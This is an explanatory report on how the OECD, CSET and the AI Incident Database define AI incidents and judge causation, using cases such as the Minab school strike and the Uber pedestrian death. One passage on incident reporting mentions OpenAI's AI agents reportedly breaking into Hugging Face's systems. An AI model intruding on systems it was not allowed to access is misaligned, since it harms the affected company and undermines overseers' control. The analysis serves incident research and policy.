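# How the OECD, CSET and MIT define AI incidents and classify AI harms

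## Where records of AI harm come from and why their causes are uncertain

An AI incident is, roughly, an event in which an AI system plays some part in harming someone. Several organisations collect reports of such events, hoping that developers and regulators will learn from them as aviation authorities learn from crashes. Each collection needs rules for deciding which events to include, what harm each one involved, and how much the AI system contributed to that harm.

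Three organisations have written the rules for defining and classifying AI incidents that others reuse most. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, has defined "AI incident" and "AI hazard" and runs an automated monitor of news reports. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, has a framework for classifying AI harm. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) use a language model to help classify incidents by cause and severity.

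The three schemes share people, categories and sources. Heather Frase, who co-wrote CSET's framework, also advised the OECD, and MIT built its severity scale on CSET's categories of harm. CSET and MIT also classify the same public collection of incidents, the AI Incident Database (AIID). The AIID's *List of taxonomies* includes both sets of labels, with a notice that contributors are responsible for their own labels. Agreement between the schemes is therefore weaker evidence than it may seem. If the journalist who covered an event never found out what the AI system did, that information will be missing from the AIID records that CSET's annotators and MIT's model classify. The OECD's monitor uses the same kind of press coverage.

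### The AI Incident Database

The Responsible AI Collaborative, a non-profit organisation, runs the AI Incident Database (AIID). Members of the public submit reports, which are mostly news stories but also include legal allegations and companies' own disclosures. Editors filter the submissions and attach each accepted report to an incident, which may have one report or dozens. In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, the editors Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) counted more than 750 incidents, some 3,300 reports and 96 named submitters. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) reports that most of the top contributors come from civil society. Industry and government have been much less involved.

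The collection has since more than doubled. In late September 2026, the newest entry on the AI Incident Database home page was number 1697, and the newest report was number 7977. These are serial numbers, not totals, but in 2024 the serial numbers were close to the editors' count.

None of these figures measures how many people AI systems have harmed, because a single entry can cover many people. One entry covers a US safety regulator's investigation of more than a dozen fatal accidents involving Tesla's Autopilot. Another covers the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which officials wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Paeth and colleagues see a continuing tension between counting the scandal as one incident and counting one for each family. They could not give exact dates for its start, because nobody knows when the faulty components entered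 the process, or for its end, because many of the children went into foster care.

The editors proposed classifying a repeated event as a "variant" if it has the same causative factors, similar harms and the same systems as a known incident. An editor must know the cause to recognise a variant, but reports of car crashes often lack the technical detail needed to distinguish one failure from another.

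The AIID's working definition of an incident, as Paeth and colleagues gave it in 2024, requires an AI system to be "implicated" in an "alleged" harm, or a near miss, that affects people, property or the environment. "Alleged" means that somebody has claimed the harm, so an editor can include the event without establishing that it happened. "Implicated" means that somebody has connected an AI system with the harm. The system could have caused the harm or made it somewhat worse, or the person who did the harm could have had the system open at the time.

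Recent entries involve AI in different ways. In one, software that transcribes medical appointments reportedly added a false claim of psychedelic mushroom use to an Australian patient's record. In another, a police lieutenant in Kansas used a licence-plate reader to monitor his estranged wife, and the technology apparently worked as designed. In a third, a man reportedly used ChatGPT to plan a knife attack that seriously injured three five-year-old boys in Zürich.

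Editors now hedge most of their titles with "reportedly" or "allegedly", though the title of the Kansas entry has neither word. In "ChatGPT was reportedly used", the hedge applies only to whether the man used ChatGPT, not to whether the attack would have gone differently if he had not.

### What it means for an AI system to cause harm

That last question applies the but-for test, which lawyers and accident investigators use to identify causes. They ask whether the harm would still have happened without a given factor if everything else had stayed the same. If not, the factor was a cause. The transcription software easily meets this test, because it is hard to see how mushrooms would have got into the patient's file without it. It is much less clear whether the chatbot was a cause in the Zürich case. According to the indictment, the attacker also practised his knife thrusts on beef, and he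 might have been determined enough to carry out the attack without a chatbot.

The but-for test has two known defects: it counts too many things as causes, and it can also miss some. The patient's decision to see a urologist was a but-for cause of the false entry, though nobody would blame that decision. And if a faulty algorithm and a prejudiced official were each enough to get a family accused of fraud, removing only one of them would not have prevented the accusation. The test therefore counts neither as a cause, although together they plainly caused the accusation.

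A contributing factor helps cause a harm together with other factors. Calling something a contributing factor is a weaker claim than saying the harm would not have happened without it, and is often the only claim the evidence supports. If the Dutch algorithm was a contributing factor, it played a real part in the accusations, but the families might have been accused even without it.

Direct and indirect causes differ in how the system leads to the harm. If a car's driving software brakes for no reason on a motorway and the car behind runs into it, the software is a direct cause of the crash. If an algorithm flags a family as suspicious and an official then demands money from them, the algorithm is at most an indirect cause, because the harm depended on somebody's decision. An indirect cause may still pass the but-for test, since the official might never have looked at that family if the algorithm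 hadn't flagged them.

Finally, harm may be actual or potential. An early AIID entry concerns Uber's self-driving cars running red lights. The editors count it as an incident, specifically a near miss, because the cars would have done harm in less lucky circumstances. They keep a separate category, "issues", for harm that has not yet occurred or been detected, and in 2024 they planned to align it with the OECD's "hazards". Wei and Heim define these terms slightly differently. They define a hazard as a condition of the system that becomes a prerequisite for an incident once the system interacts with the outside world, and an incident as an event that did harm or could have.

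Actual and potential harm are not always easy to tell apart. One AIID entry concerns YouTube's recommendation algorithm, which allegedly showed more election-fraud content to users who already doubted the result. Paeth and colleagues say it is unclear whether this harmed anyone in particular. They index such cases anyway because they consider damage to a society's political life a harm in itself, but they admit that these entries are perhaps the hardest to analyse or compare.

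In a November 2025 review, Wei and Heim found that no consensus definition of an AI incident had emerged as of July 2025. A shared definition would help with counting incidents, but it would not supply the facts needed for a but-for test, which determines whether the harm would have happened without the AI system. Those facts are scarce for other reasons.

### Why the evidence is missing

Paeth and colleagues distinguish information that is unavailable to whoever records an incident from information that is unattainable by anyone. Unavailable information usually sits inside a company. Editors who work from public sources rarely learn which model was running, how the operator had configured it, or how many people it affected, so they struggle to judge both severity and cause. The developer and the operator know more, but they may still be unable to establish what happened if a customer altered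 the system or joined it to other software, or if the logs recorded too little or were destroyed. Information lost in these ways is unattainable, even if a law compels companies to report incidents.

The editors say it may be impossible to establish causation, because a but-for claim is about what would have happened otherwise, which nobody observed. They are right, but some causal questions are easier to answer than others. Engineers can rerun a transcription program on the same recording, for example, but they cannot rerun a war.

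The editors recommended recording the uncertainty, but in 2024 the AIID's core editing method had no explicit way to do so. Annotators for Goals, Methods, and Failures, a separate classification on the same platform, marked each technical cause as "known" or "potential" and kept the passage of the report they relied on. By then they had covered 188 incidents, while CSET's scheme covered 214. Most incidents in the database had neither classification.

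An independent investigation would be the natural way to establish what caused an AI incident, but such investigations are seldom held. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 GovAI policy brief by Zaheed Kara, uses the example of a breach in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. Californian officials said that the event fell below the state's legal threshold for reporting. OpenAI notified the European Union's authorities, but EU rules do not require an outside investigation or routine sharing of what developers learn. A limited, voluntary inquiry followed, which produced some concrete lessons but left important questions open. The public learned of this and similar incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators and the companies involved, which is some evidence that the mandatory reporting channels are not working well.

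GovAI recommends independent investigation of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, and rules on which data developers must preserve. The preservation rules matter as much as the investigations, because once the logs are gone, an investigator can find out little more than a journalist could.

Incident reporting is more developed in older industries such as aviation. One study that Wei and Heim cite estimated that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reach the US aviation regulator's reporting systems. At least ten other sources supplement the main one, sometimes adding details about a collision already on file. Nobody could produce a comparable figure for AI, and Wei and Heim describe the investigation of AI incidents as still immature.

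### The Minab school strike

The missile attack on the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran, illustrates most of these difficulties. It happened on 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran. O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that 156 civilians were killed, 120 of them children, but Klare (2026) reports more than 170 deaths in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*.

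The US military was using the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that combines intelligence from many sources and helps officers choose and rank targets. The military struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

*Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) summarises the fullest public account of what went wrong, which officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review gave to Bloomberg. The failures they described were bad intelligence, outdated satellite imagery and too much trust in Maven. US databases listed the compound as a Revolutionary Guard site, although walls and separate entrances had cut the school off from the neighbouring base by about 2017. An analyst noticed changes in 2019 but logged them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. The site was entered into Maven with other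 candidates, and Maven recommended it as a target for the first day. Some users expected Maven to flag outdated records, though it is unclear why.

According to Torpey, Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault and that the company "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". After the strike, Palantir added a feature that looks for such deficiencies. It has reportedly caught some anomalies already, so the check was at least feasible.

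Other sources point to causes besides over-reliance. In March, Albergotti's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (2026) cited former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign, who blamed the analysts who had compiled the target lists. Albergotti argued that AI would have been unlikely to make the same error. In July, The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relayed a CNN story in which three sources said that officials, for the sake of "expediency", had ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence. The sources said these warnings appeared in the Pentagon's own target-development platform. If they meant Maven, their account is hard to reconcile with Bloomberg's, in which users waited for a warning that the software would not give.

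The role of Claude, Anthropic's language model, is even less clear. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude, embedded in Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. Albergotti says it scans and summarises documents. An AIID editor who worked from these articles could not tell whether Claude proposed targets or only summarised documents, let alone what it did with the file on Minab.

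In September a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack by failing to do everything feasible to verify the target. The finding concerns a state's duties, not software. The Pentagon had not published its own review when O'Connor wrote on 26 November, although a US official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school had been struck.

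The Bloomberg account deserves more weight than Albergotti's because it came later and from people involved in the review, although they too were anonymous. The two accounts are also easier to reconcile than their headlines suggest, because trusting software too much is a human mistake.

On that account, the outdated record passes the but-for test. Military experts told Albergotti that the site would have come off the list had anyone identified it as a school. It is less clear whether Maven passes the same test. Without it, the compound would probably still have been on a list that Central Command, which ran the campaign, had kept for years. But Maven condensed hours of target-list work into minutes, and Bloomberg's sources said that the pace of the opening assault left less time for confirmation. A slower review might have found the school's website or its Google Maps entry. It might also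 have missed them, since Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and the record had been wrong for about nine years without anyone correcting it. The Pentagon's report, if it is ever published, could establish what Maven displayed and who read it, but not whether officers working without Maven would have noticed the school.

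## What the OECD counts as an AI incident or hazard

The OECD calls an event an AI incident if an AI system has led to harm, and an AI hazard if an AI system plausibly could lead to harm. Neither category quite fits an event like the one at Minab, where people were certainly harmed but the AI system's role is in doubt.

### The 2024 definitions

Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, define an AI incident as "an event, circumstance or series of events" in which "the development, use or malfunction" of at least one AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" any of four kinds of harm:

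- (a) injury or other harm to the health of a person or group;
- (b) disruption of the management and operation of critical infrastructure;
- (c) human rights violations, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, labour rights or intellectual property;
- (d) harm to property, communities or the environment.

An event is an AI hazard if it "could plausibly lead to" an AI incident, and this includes near misses. The AIID's editors list Uber's self-driving cars running red lights as an incident, but under the OECD's rules it would be a hazard, so the two collections' totals measure different things.

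The definition of a serious AI incident uses the same causal wording but sets a higher threshold of harm. It requires a death or serious harm to health, a "serious and irreversible" disruption of infrastructure, or serious harm under (c) or (d). An AI disaster is a serious incident that disrupts a community or society and may strain or exceed its own resources. A serious AI hazard could plausibly lead to a serious incident or a disaster.

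The word "plausibly" appears only in the definitions of hazards, where it refers to harm that has not happened. It therefore doesn't apply to the knife attack in Zürich, where people were injured but ChatGPT's role is uncertain. Classifying the attack as a hazard would suggest that nobody had been hurt yet.

The OECD clarifies that "use" includes misuse, intentional or not, so the Kansas lieutenant's use of a licence-plate reader could qualify. Harm during development also counts, such as when a developer infringes copyright by training a model on proprietary material. AI systems may cause an incident by interacting, and small incidents may add up to a serious one. The phrase "series of events" means a recorder could treat the whole Dutch benefits scandal as one serious incident, but it does not specify whether each family's case is an incident too.

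The four kinds of harm are also broad. Health includes mental health. Hate speech, misinformation and damage to a person's reputation fall under rights, while financial loss and damage to a company's reputation fall under property. Many complaints about an AI system would involve at least one of these harms, so whether they meet the definition often depends on the causal phrase.

Each jurisdiction sets its own threshold for a serious incident and decides which incidents and hazards to cover. Countries also differ on what infrastructure is critical, so harm to an election falls under (b) where elections count as critical infrastructure and under (d) elsewhere.

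The definitions drew on an earlier OECD survey, *Stocktaking for the Development of an AI Incident Definition*, which covered more than 30 frameworks, standards and laws in 2023. Perset and Aranda list eleven dimensions of harm from the survey, including type, severity, geographic scale and reversibility. None concerns how much an AI system contributed to the harm. One dimension does distinguish "direct" from "indirect" harm, but it uses these terms to separate harm to individuals from harm to groups, society or the environment.

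### Where "directly or indirectly" comes from

The OECD took its causal wording from the European Union's AI Act. It modelled its definitions partly on the Act's draft definition of a serious incident, which covered any "incident or malfunctioning of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to" listed harms. The European Parliament adopted that text on 13 March 2024, and an OECD committee approved Perset and Aranda's paper the next day. The paper's clarifications don't explain what "directly or indirectly" means.

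The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) uses the but-for test to define causation for the purposes of the Act. A malfunction, for example, counts as a cause when "without it, the harm in its concrete form would not have occurred". The Commission considers it enough that the harm would more likely than not have been absent.

In all of the OECD's examples of indirect causation, a person or organisation acts on a system's mistake. For example, a doctor misdiagnoses a patient after an AI system misreads a scan, a lender refuses a loan because a scoring system wrongly marked the applicant as unreliable, or an employer considers only the applicants whom a biased recruitment system has let through.

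The draft then limits causation to cases in which people used the system for its intended purpose or misused it in a reasonably foreseeable way, and it excludes incidents due to users' unexpected errors. The OECD's definition has no such limit, so the draft is a poor guide to what the OECD means on misuse, even though the European Commission says it wants to align with the OECD wherever possible.

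The Act has an explicit rule for uncertain causes, which the OECD's definition lacks. The European Union's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents* (2024) requires the provider of a high-risk system to report an incident once it has established a causal link "or the reasonable likelihood of such a link", and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The provider must also tell the authorities before changing the system in any way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The Commission's draft gives changes to log files as an example. This requirement would protect some of the evidence needed to establish causes.

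### The reporting framework

*Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, a later paper by Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), covers what an incident report should contain. They gathered 88 candidate criteria from four sources: the OECD's framework for classifying AI systems, its portal on product recalls, its incident monitor (AIM), and the AIID. They kept the ten criteria that appeared in at least three of the sources and added 19 that supplied missing detail.

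Seven of the resulting 29 criteria are mandatory. A reporter must give a title, a description, supporting material, the severity, the type of harm, information about themselves, and an account of how the AI system relates to the incident. This last item, criterion 3, has seven options, and reporters may select as many as apply and add text to each. The first three options below count as direct involvement and the next three as indirect.

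| Option | What it covers | The OECD's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Direct cause | The system is the main reason for the incident, through a malfunction or wrong output | A self-driving car misreads road signals and crashes |
| Contributing factor | The system played a secondary part | A traffic management system adds to congestion during an emergency response |
| Failure to act | The system missed a problem that people expected it to handle | A fraud detector fails to flag suspicious transactions, and somebody loses money |
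| Overreliance and intentional misuse | A person trusted the system too much, or deliberately misused it | A doctor accepts a wrong treatment from a diagnostic tool; somebody uses a security system's facial recognition to watch people without their consent |
| Human error | A developer, operator or user made a mistake | A data scientist trains a model on flawed data; an operator misreads its recommendations; a driver stops a self-driving car from changing lanes to avoid a collision |
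| Failure to comply with legal frameworks | The system works as intended but breaks the law | A system violates users' privacy rights under data protection law |
| Other | Any other link, which the reporter describes | None |

These options mix several kinds of information. "Direct cause" and "contributing factor" describe how large a part the system played. "Failure to act", "overreliance" and "human error" describe what went wrong. The legal option describes a breach, which can occur without causing any other harm.

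The options therefore overlap, even in the OECD's own examples. A reporter could call the diagnostic tool that suggested the wrong treatment a direct cause as well as a case of overreliance, because its output was wrong. The data scientist's flawed model also gives wrong outputs, but the OECD lists it under human error, as indirect involvement. Most AI systems that fail were built with some questionable human choice, so a developer's employee might reasonably tick "human error" where an injured customer would tick "direct cause". The framework accepts reports from both.

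Criterion 3 has no field for how sure the reporter is, and no option for "unknown". A reporter with doubts can explain them in the text, but nobody could filter or count the doubtful cases. Two other mandatory criteria help a little by requiring reporters to state their relation to the incident and attach supporting material. A reader can then at least tell an engineer with access to the logs from someone who read about the incident in a newspaper.

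The AI system's name, its developer, the date and the country are all optional. Someone could therefore submit a complete report that an AI system directly caused a death without identifying the system. Steps to reproduce the incident are also optional, though they would be the best evidence of cause on the form when engineers can rerun the failure. Perset and colleagues designed the framework for anyone to use, and they suggest that authorities may want further guidelines for collecting information about causes from people with privileged access.

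### How AIM classifies the news

The OECD's own collection, the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM), takes its events from the press. A news platform called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same happening into an "event". The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, in its version of September 2025, sets out the steps that follow:

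1. AIM retrieves events that Event Registry has tagged with concepts such as machine learning, self-driving cars or facial recognition.
2. GPT-4o mini, a small language model from OpenAI, reads each event's summary and filters out those that seem irrelevant. The larger GPT-4o then classifies the rest as incidents, hazards or unrelated events.
3. The same two models classify each article separately, this time from its text. If the articles disagree, the event takes the most common label.
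4. Another OpenAI model, o3-mini, writes a title, a summary and metadata such as harm type and severity. It works from three articles by different outlets, which AIM selects by the outlets' rank in their countries.
5. AIM finds the ten existing events with the most similar summaries, and o3-mini decides whether the new event belongs with any of them.

If GPT-4o first labels an event an incident but two of its three articles are then labelled hazards, the event becomes a hazard. The final label does not show whether the articles disagreed about whether anyone was harmed or one gave more detail about the AI system than the others. When several outlets print versions of the same agency story, their votes are not independent, so a clear majority may reflect only one reporter's account of the cause.

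The process runs daily on events that are one to four days old. AIM adds articles to an event for four days, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to be recorded as a separate event. AIM generates the summary and metadata when the event enters the collection. This timing suits news monitoring but is bad for establishing causes, because investigators seldom finish in four days.

The methodology gives two figures for how many incidents or hazards AIM detects a day. One is around 10, out of about 1,000 AI-related events, and the other is 30 on average. The OECD does not explain the difference, and no newer figure has replaced them.

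AIM has adopted parts of the reporting framework, but criterion 3 does not appear to be one of them. In late September 2026, visitors to the OECD's public AIM page could filter events by country, industry, harm type, affected group and the system's level of autonomy, among other things, but not by how the system was related to the incident. According to Perset and colleagues, AIM's records have a section on why the event is an AI incident. A causal claim could appear there, but as prose, which would be hard to count.

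The OECD also plans to accept reports from the public on the new form and to add court rulings and regulators' decisions, which would be better evidence of cause than early press coverage. It was still developing the submission process in September 2025. A year later, its front page described AIM as an "automated media discourse monitor" and said it was still in beta.

### What AIM's figures measure

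AIM's figures measure press coverage of AI incidents and hazards, which can rise or fall for reasons unrelated to how many occur. The OECD's *AI Incidents* overview describes an exponential increase in incidents in the available data, but adds that reported cases are probably a small subset of the total. In September 2026, AIM's front page showed incidents falling as a share of all AI news. Both can be true if AI news overall grows faster than the number of reported incidents.

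The same caution applies to the OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026), which sorts AIM's reports into 14 themes, covering subjects such as synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health. It describes each theme's share of coverage as increasing, intermittent or declining. A theme's share can decline while its incidents become more common, if another theme grows faster. AIM also switched from older machine-learning techniques to language models in November 2024. The OECD has been reclassifying the earlier events, and comparisons across that date are unreliable until it finishes.

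Researchers who want a list of harms rather than a measure of news coverage have to filter AIM first. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) combined AIM with the AIID and a third database, AIAAIC, to see whether companies had warned investors about the kinds of harm their AI systems later caused. A language model read the summary of each AIM event missing from the other databases and kept the event only if harm had occurred and AI was "part of how the harm came about". The model had to quote a supporting passage. Merging duplicates left 9,001 incidents, 6,129 of them from AIM.

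That screen tests whether AI was a contributing factor, and it is more explicit about cause than anything in AIM's published method. But its only outcomes are keep and drop, and it relies on a summary of press reports. In the later coding, harm alleged in a lawsuit or complaint counted as reported. The researchers' coding of 100 incidents agreed very closely with a human's, but they compared labels such as the type of risk and who suffered the harm, not whether the screen had correctly identified AI's role.

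Of the 9,001 incidents, 1,901 involved a company with US securities filings from both before and after the event. In half of these, the company's filings had never mentioned the relevant type of risk. Filings mentioned it for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but for only 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation. A company may also disclose a type of risk without mentioning the incident itself. Companies reported fewer than 2% of the incidents in their filings, so securities disclosures will rarely supply the causal evidence that press reports lack.

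Allmendinger and colleagues warn that incident databases miss unreported incidents and overrepresent large, English-speaking companies. Of the 9,001 pooled incidents, 3,828 involve malicious use. In 1,706 of those, the sources named no organisation that had provided or deployed the AI system, which makes it hard to identify the system and determine what it contributed to a fraud.

### The Minab strike under the OECD's rules

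Nobody disputes that the missile attack on the school in Minab killed people, so if it was an AI incident, it was a serious one. Doubts about the role of Maven, the military's targeting platform, do not lower the severity, because severity depends only on the harm.

Whether the strike was an AI incident depends on how one reads "leads to" in the OECD's definition. Pentagon officials told Bloomberg that too much trust in Maven contributed to the strike. If so, the OECD would probably count it as an AI incident, because its form treats even a secondary role as a direct link.

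The Commission's but-for test is harder to meet, since the military might well have attacked the compound without Maven. But because the test includes the words "in its concrete form", Maven would still count as a cause of the deaths if a slower campaign would have hit the building when it was empty. The AI Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military purposes, but its wording can serve as a comparison.

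A reporter who trusted the Bloomberg account could tick "contributing factor" and "overreliance" under criterion 3. "Direct cause" would be hard to defend, because Maven's recommendation repeated a mistake that people had made years earlier. "Failure to act" depends on whether people expected Maven to catch outdated records, and the OECD does not specify whose expectation counts. Some users did expect this, but Palantir says that was not its responsibility.

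"Human error" fits any officials who ignored warnings in the software. It is a weaker fit for the analyst who logged the site's changes in an unconnected system, because the OECD's examples concern mistakes in building, running or using the AI system itself. The outdated record, which is the best-supported cause of the strike, might have to go under "other". The language model Claude, whose role remains unclear, might have to go there too.

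Someone recording the event who thought Maven's role was unproven could classify it as a hazard instead of an incident. A targeting platform that does not flag outdated records could plausibly lead to an attack on a school, even if it did not contribute to this one. That classification would be easy to defend, but it would exclude the deaths from any count of AI harm.

AIM's four-day window is a particular problem for this strike. Any AIM record made from the first coverage would have a summary written months before CNN reported the ignored warnings in July and the United Nations finding came in September. If the first articles did not mention AI, there would have been no basis for Event Registry to tag the strike as an AI event, and the strike could have entered AIM only through later stories.

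## What CSET counts as harm directly linked to AI

CSET's causal rule is stricter than the OECD's. The OECD counts an event if an AI system "directly or indirectly" leads to harm, but CSET counts it only if the harm would not have occurred without the AI system's behaviour. Annotators who cannot establish this must exclude the event or mark the link as unclear.

### The four elements of AI harm

CSET built its framework after a year of annotating about 100 incidents from the AIID. Hoffmann and Frase (2023), in *Adding Structure to AI Harm*, require four elements:

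1. an entity, such as a person, a company, a place or the natural environment, that experiences
2. a harm event or a harm issue, which has
3. a direct link to the behaviour of
4. an AI system.

If any element is missing, there is no AI harm. A harm event is harm that definitely occurred, while a harm issue is harm that did not occur but reasonably could have.

The framework also divides harm into tangible and intangible. Other people can observe and verify tangible harm, such as a broken arm, lost income or a damaged car, but they can't directly observe intangible harm, such as psychological suffering or a violation of rights. One AIID entry concerns a Scottish football club whose AI camera kept mistaking a referee's bald head for the ball, so viewers missed much of the match. Some people would call that an inconvenience, while others would say it caused the referee or the fans real distress.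 CSET's annotators disagreed more often about intangible harm and were most consistent about deaths.

For tangible harm in the AIID, CSET also distinguishes near misses, in which harm was imminent, from other harm issues. Hoffmann and Frase give the example of a self-driving car that fails to detect a red light when the sun is at a certain angle. The failure is a harm event if the car hits a pedestrian, a near miss if the pedestrian jumps clear at the last second, and a harm issue without imminent harm if the junction is empty. Because the software makes the same mistake in all three cases, a count of harm events alone would be a poor measure of how often it fails.

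Hoffmann and Frase leave "AI system" for the framework's users to define, because no definition is generally accepted. Governments often keep theirs vague so that they don't accidentally exempt a technology from regulation. Academic definitions tend to depend on how a system works, which public reports of incidents rarely explain. The right definition also depends on the research. Someone studying automated welfare decisions may want to include simple rules, while someone studying image generators would not. Hoffmann and Frase ask users to document their definition so that others can compare results.

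The choice of what counts as AI can by itself decide whether a case counts as AI harm. For the AIID, CSET includes machine learning and similar techniques but excludes statistical and rule-based algorithms. One incident concerns a formula for estimating kidney function that doctors had used for decades. Its multiplier for race understated the risk to Black patients. Hoffmann and Frase accept that the formula was directly linked to harm, but they do not count the harm as AI harm because the formula was not AI.

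### The direct-link rule

For a harm to be directly linked to AI, Hoffmann and Frase require the AI system to be "instrumental enough that the harm would not have occurred" if the system had not been involved or had behaved differently. The system need not be the only cause. The AI itself must pass this but-for test, not just a larger product that contains it. In CSET's example, a child dials a random number and runs up an expensive phone call. The phone may have an AI assistant, but the assistant has nothing to do with the call.

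Hoffmann and Frase count the 2018 death of a pedestrian in Arizona as harm directly linked to AI. A self-driving Uber struck and killed Elaine Herzberg (*Incident 4* in the AI Incident Database). The car's model had difficulty classifying jaywalkers as pedestrians, so it recognised her too late.

The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, however, found that the probable cause was the human operator's failure to monitor the road because she had been looking at her phone throughout the trip. She began to steer away 0.02 seconds before the impact. The agency also blamed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, its weak oversight of operators, and its failure to guard against automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. In testimony to the US Senate, the NTSB added that the impaired pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk and Arizona's insufficient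 supervision of automated car testing had contributed to the crash.

The NTSB does not list the software's late recognition, but its finding is compatible with CSET's. Either an attentive operator or better software would probably have prevented the death, so both failures can pass the but-for test. The NTSB singles out a probable cause, whereas CSET asks only whether the AI's behaviour was one of the causes.

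Deepfake pornography counts as an AI harm even though the software works as its developer intended. A user chooses to make fake sexual images of a real person, and the images damage that person's reputation or mental health. Whether the harm would have happened without AI depends on how narrowly an annotator describes it. Those particular images would not exist, but the user might have made a cruder humiliating fake with ordinary editing software.

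CSET uses the 2017 crash of a driverless metro train in Delhi as its example of a harm that was not an AI harm. The train went through a depot wall during a trial period. Hoffmann and Frase say that staff had failed to apply the brakes after a maintenance check. The AI Incident Database still lists the crash, as *Incident 31*, and attributes it to faulty brakes. Of the 29 press reports in that entry, some attribute the crash to brake failure and others to human error, and the metro company suspended four officials. Under either explanation, the driving software was not the cause, so CSET's classification would be the same.

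The rule is less clear than this example suggests, because "not involved" and "behaved differently" are separate comparisons. The Delhi train would still have rolled into the wall without the AI, but it might have stopped in time if the AI had detected the movement and applied the brakes. If annotators may imagine any better behaviour, the crash could count as an AI harm. To exclude it, they need some idea of what the system was supposed to do, and the framework does not specify where to find this.

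The Delhi crash could count under the OECD's wider wording, which includes harm that the "use" of an AI system leads to indirectly. The OECD's reporting form also treats an operator's mistake as one kind of involvement. Much depends on whether "the AI system" means the driving software or the whole train. AIM, the OECD's news monitor, used a broad interpretation in a similar case. *Fatal Accident on Shanghai Driverless Metro Due to AI System Failure* (2022) describes the death of a passenger who was trapped by a platform door and then struck by a driverless train. The record classifies the death as a direct harm caused by the AI system, although it also mentions a manual override of the safety controls and a delayed emergency stop. The case for including Delhi is weaker because that train reportedly rolled back down a ramp while staff were taking it to be washed.

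### Harms that the rule misses

Like the but-for test it draws on, CSET's rule misses harms with two sufficient causes, such as the faulty algorithm and the prejudiced official in the Dutch example. It can miss a harm even when both causes are AI systems. Suppose an employer rejects anyone whom either of two AI screening tools marks as unsuitable, and both tools wrongly mark a qualified applicant as unsuitable. Her rejection would not count as AI harm under CSET's rule, even though software alone caused it.

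An annotator could avoid this result by treating the two tools as one system, but that would not help if the second cause were a person.

The test also has trouble with small increases in risk. Suppose that 2 in every 10,000 people have a certain kind of medical emergency each year, and that using a particular chatbot raises the risk to 3 in 10,000. Among a million users, there would be about 300 emergencies instead of 200. The chatbot would be responsible for 100 extra emergencies, but nobody could tell which ones. If it never prevents an emergency and nothing else distinguishes the cases, the chance that it caused any particular one is:

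(300 − 200) / 300 = 1/3

Each emergency would therefore probably have happened anyway, so an annotator who applied the test to all 300 would count no AI harms. That count is too low, but counting all 300 because they involved a chatbot user would be too high.

The one-third figure is correct only if the chatbot never prevents an emergency. If it prevented 50, it must have caused 150 to bring the total to 300, and the chance that it caused any given case would rise to one half. If it prevented none, the risk would have to more than double, to above 4 in 10,000, before the chatbot was more likely than not to have caused a given case.

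Researchers could still detect the extra 100 by comparing a million users with a million similar people who did not use the chatbot. If the chatbot had no effect, chance would produce a gap of more than about 40 emergencies only one time in 20. This comparison requires data on people who were not harmed, which an incident database does not contain.

### The case for a strict rule

The best argument for the direct-link rule is that it helps different people count the same things. Hoffmann and Frase point out that the AIID and another incident database, AIAAIC, both show a steep rise in incidents but very different totals, probably in part because they define harm differently. If any contribution from AI were enough, each annotator would have to decide how small a contribution was too small. The but-for test replaces that judgement with a yes-or-no question. Each case counted under this strict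 rule should be easier to defend, although the total will be too low.

The AIID's editors now use a similar test. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) tells them to ask whether the harm would "probably have occurred in substantially the same way" without the AI system, though AI need not be the sole or dominant cause. "Probably" makes the test easier to apply when evidence is incomplete, but the emergencies in the chatbot example would still fail it. Some might enter the AIID anyway because it records allegations, and the number would then depend on how many families publicly blamed the chatbot.

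This defence is stronger for identifying harm than for establishing its link to AI, because annotators can check whether somebody broke an arm but cannot observe what would have happened without the software. A strict rule may therefore still produce inconsistent answers about the link.

### How CSET annotated the AIID

CSET's annotators could record some of that uncertainty. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1* lists one field for whether the incident involved an AI system and another for whether the technology had a direct and clear link to the outcome. Annotators could answer "yes", "no" or "maybe" to both. "Maybe" meant in the first field that the system was hard to distinguish from ordinary automation, and in the second that the link was unclear. Annotators then used these answers and those about the harm and the victim to assess the level of tangible AI harm. The instructions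 asked them to explain why if they chose "unclear" or left the level blank.

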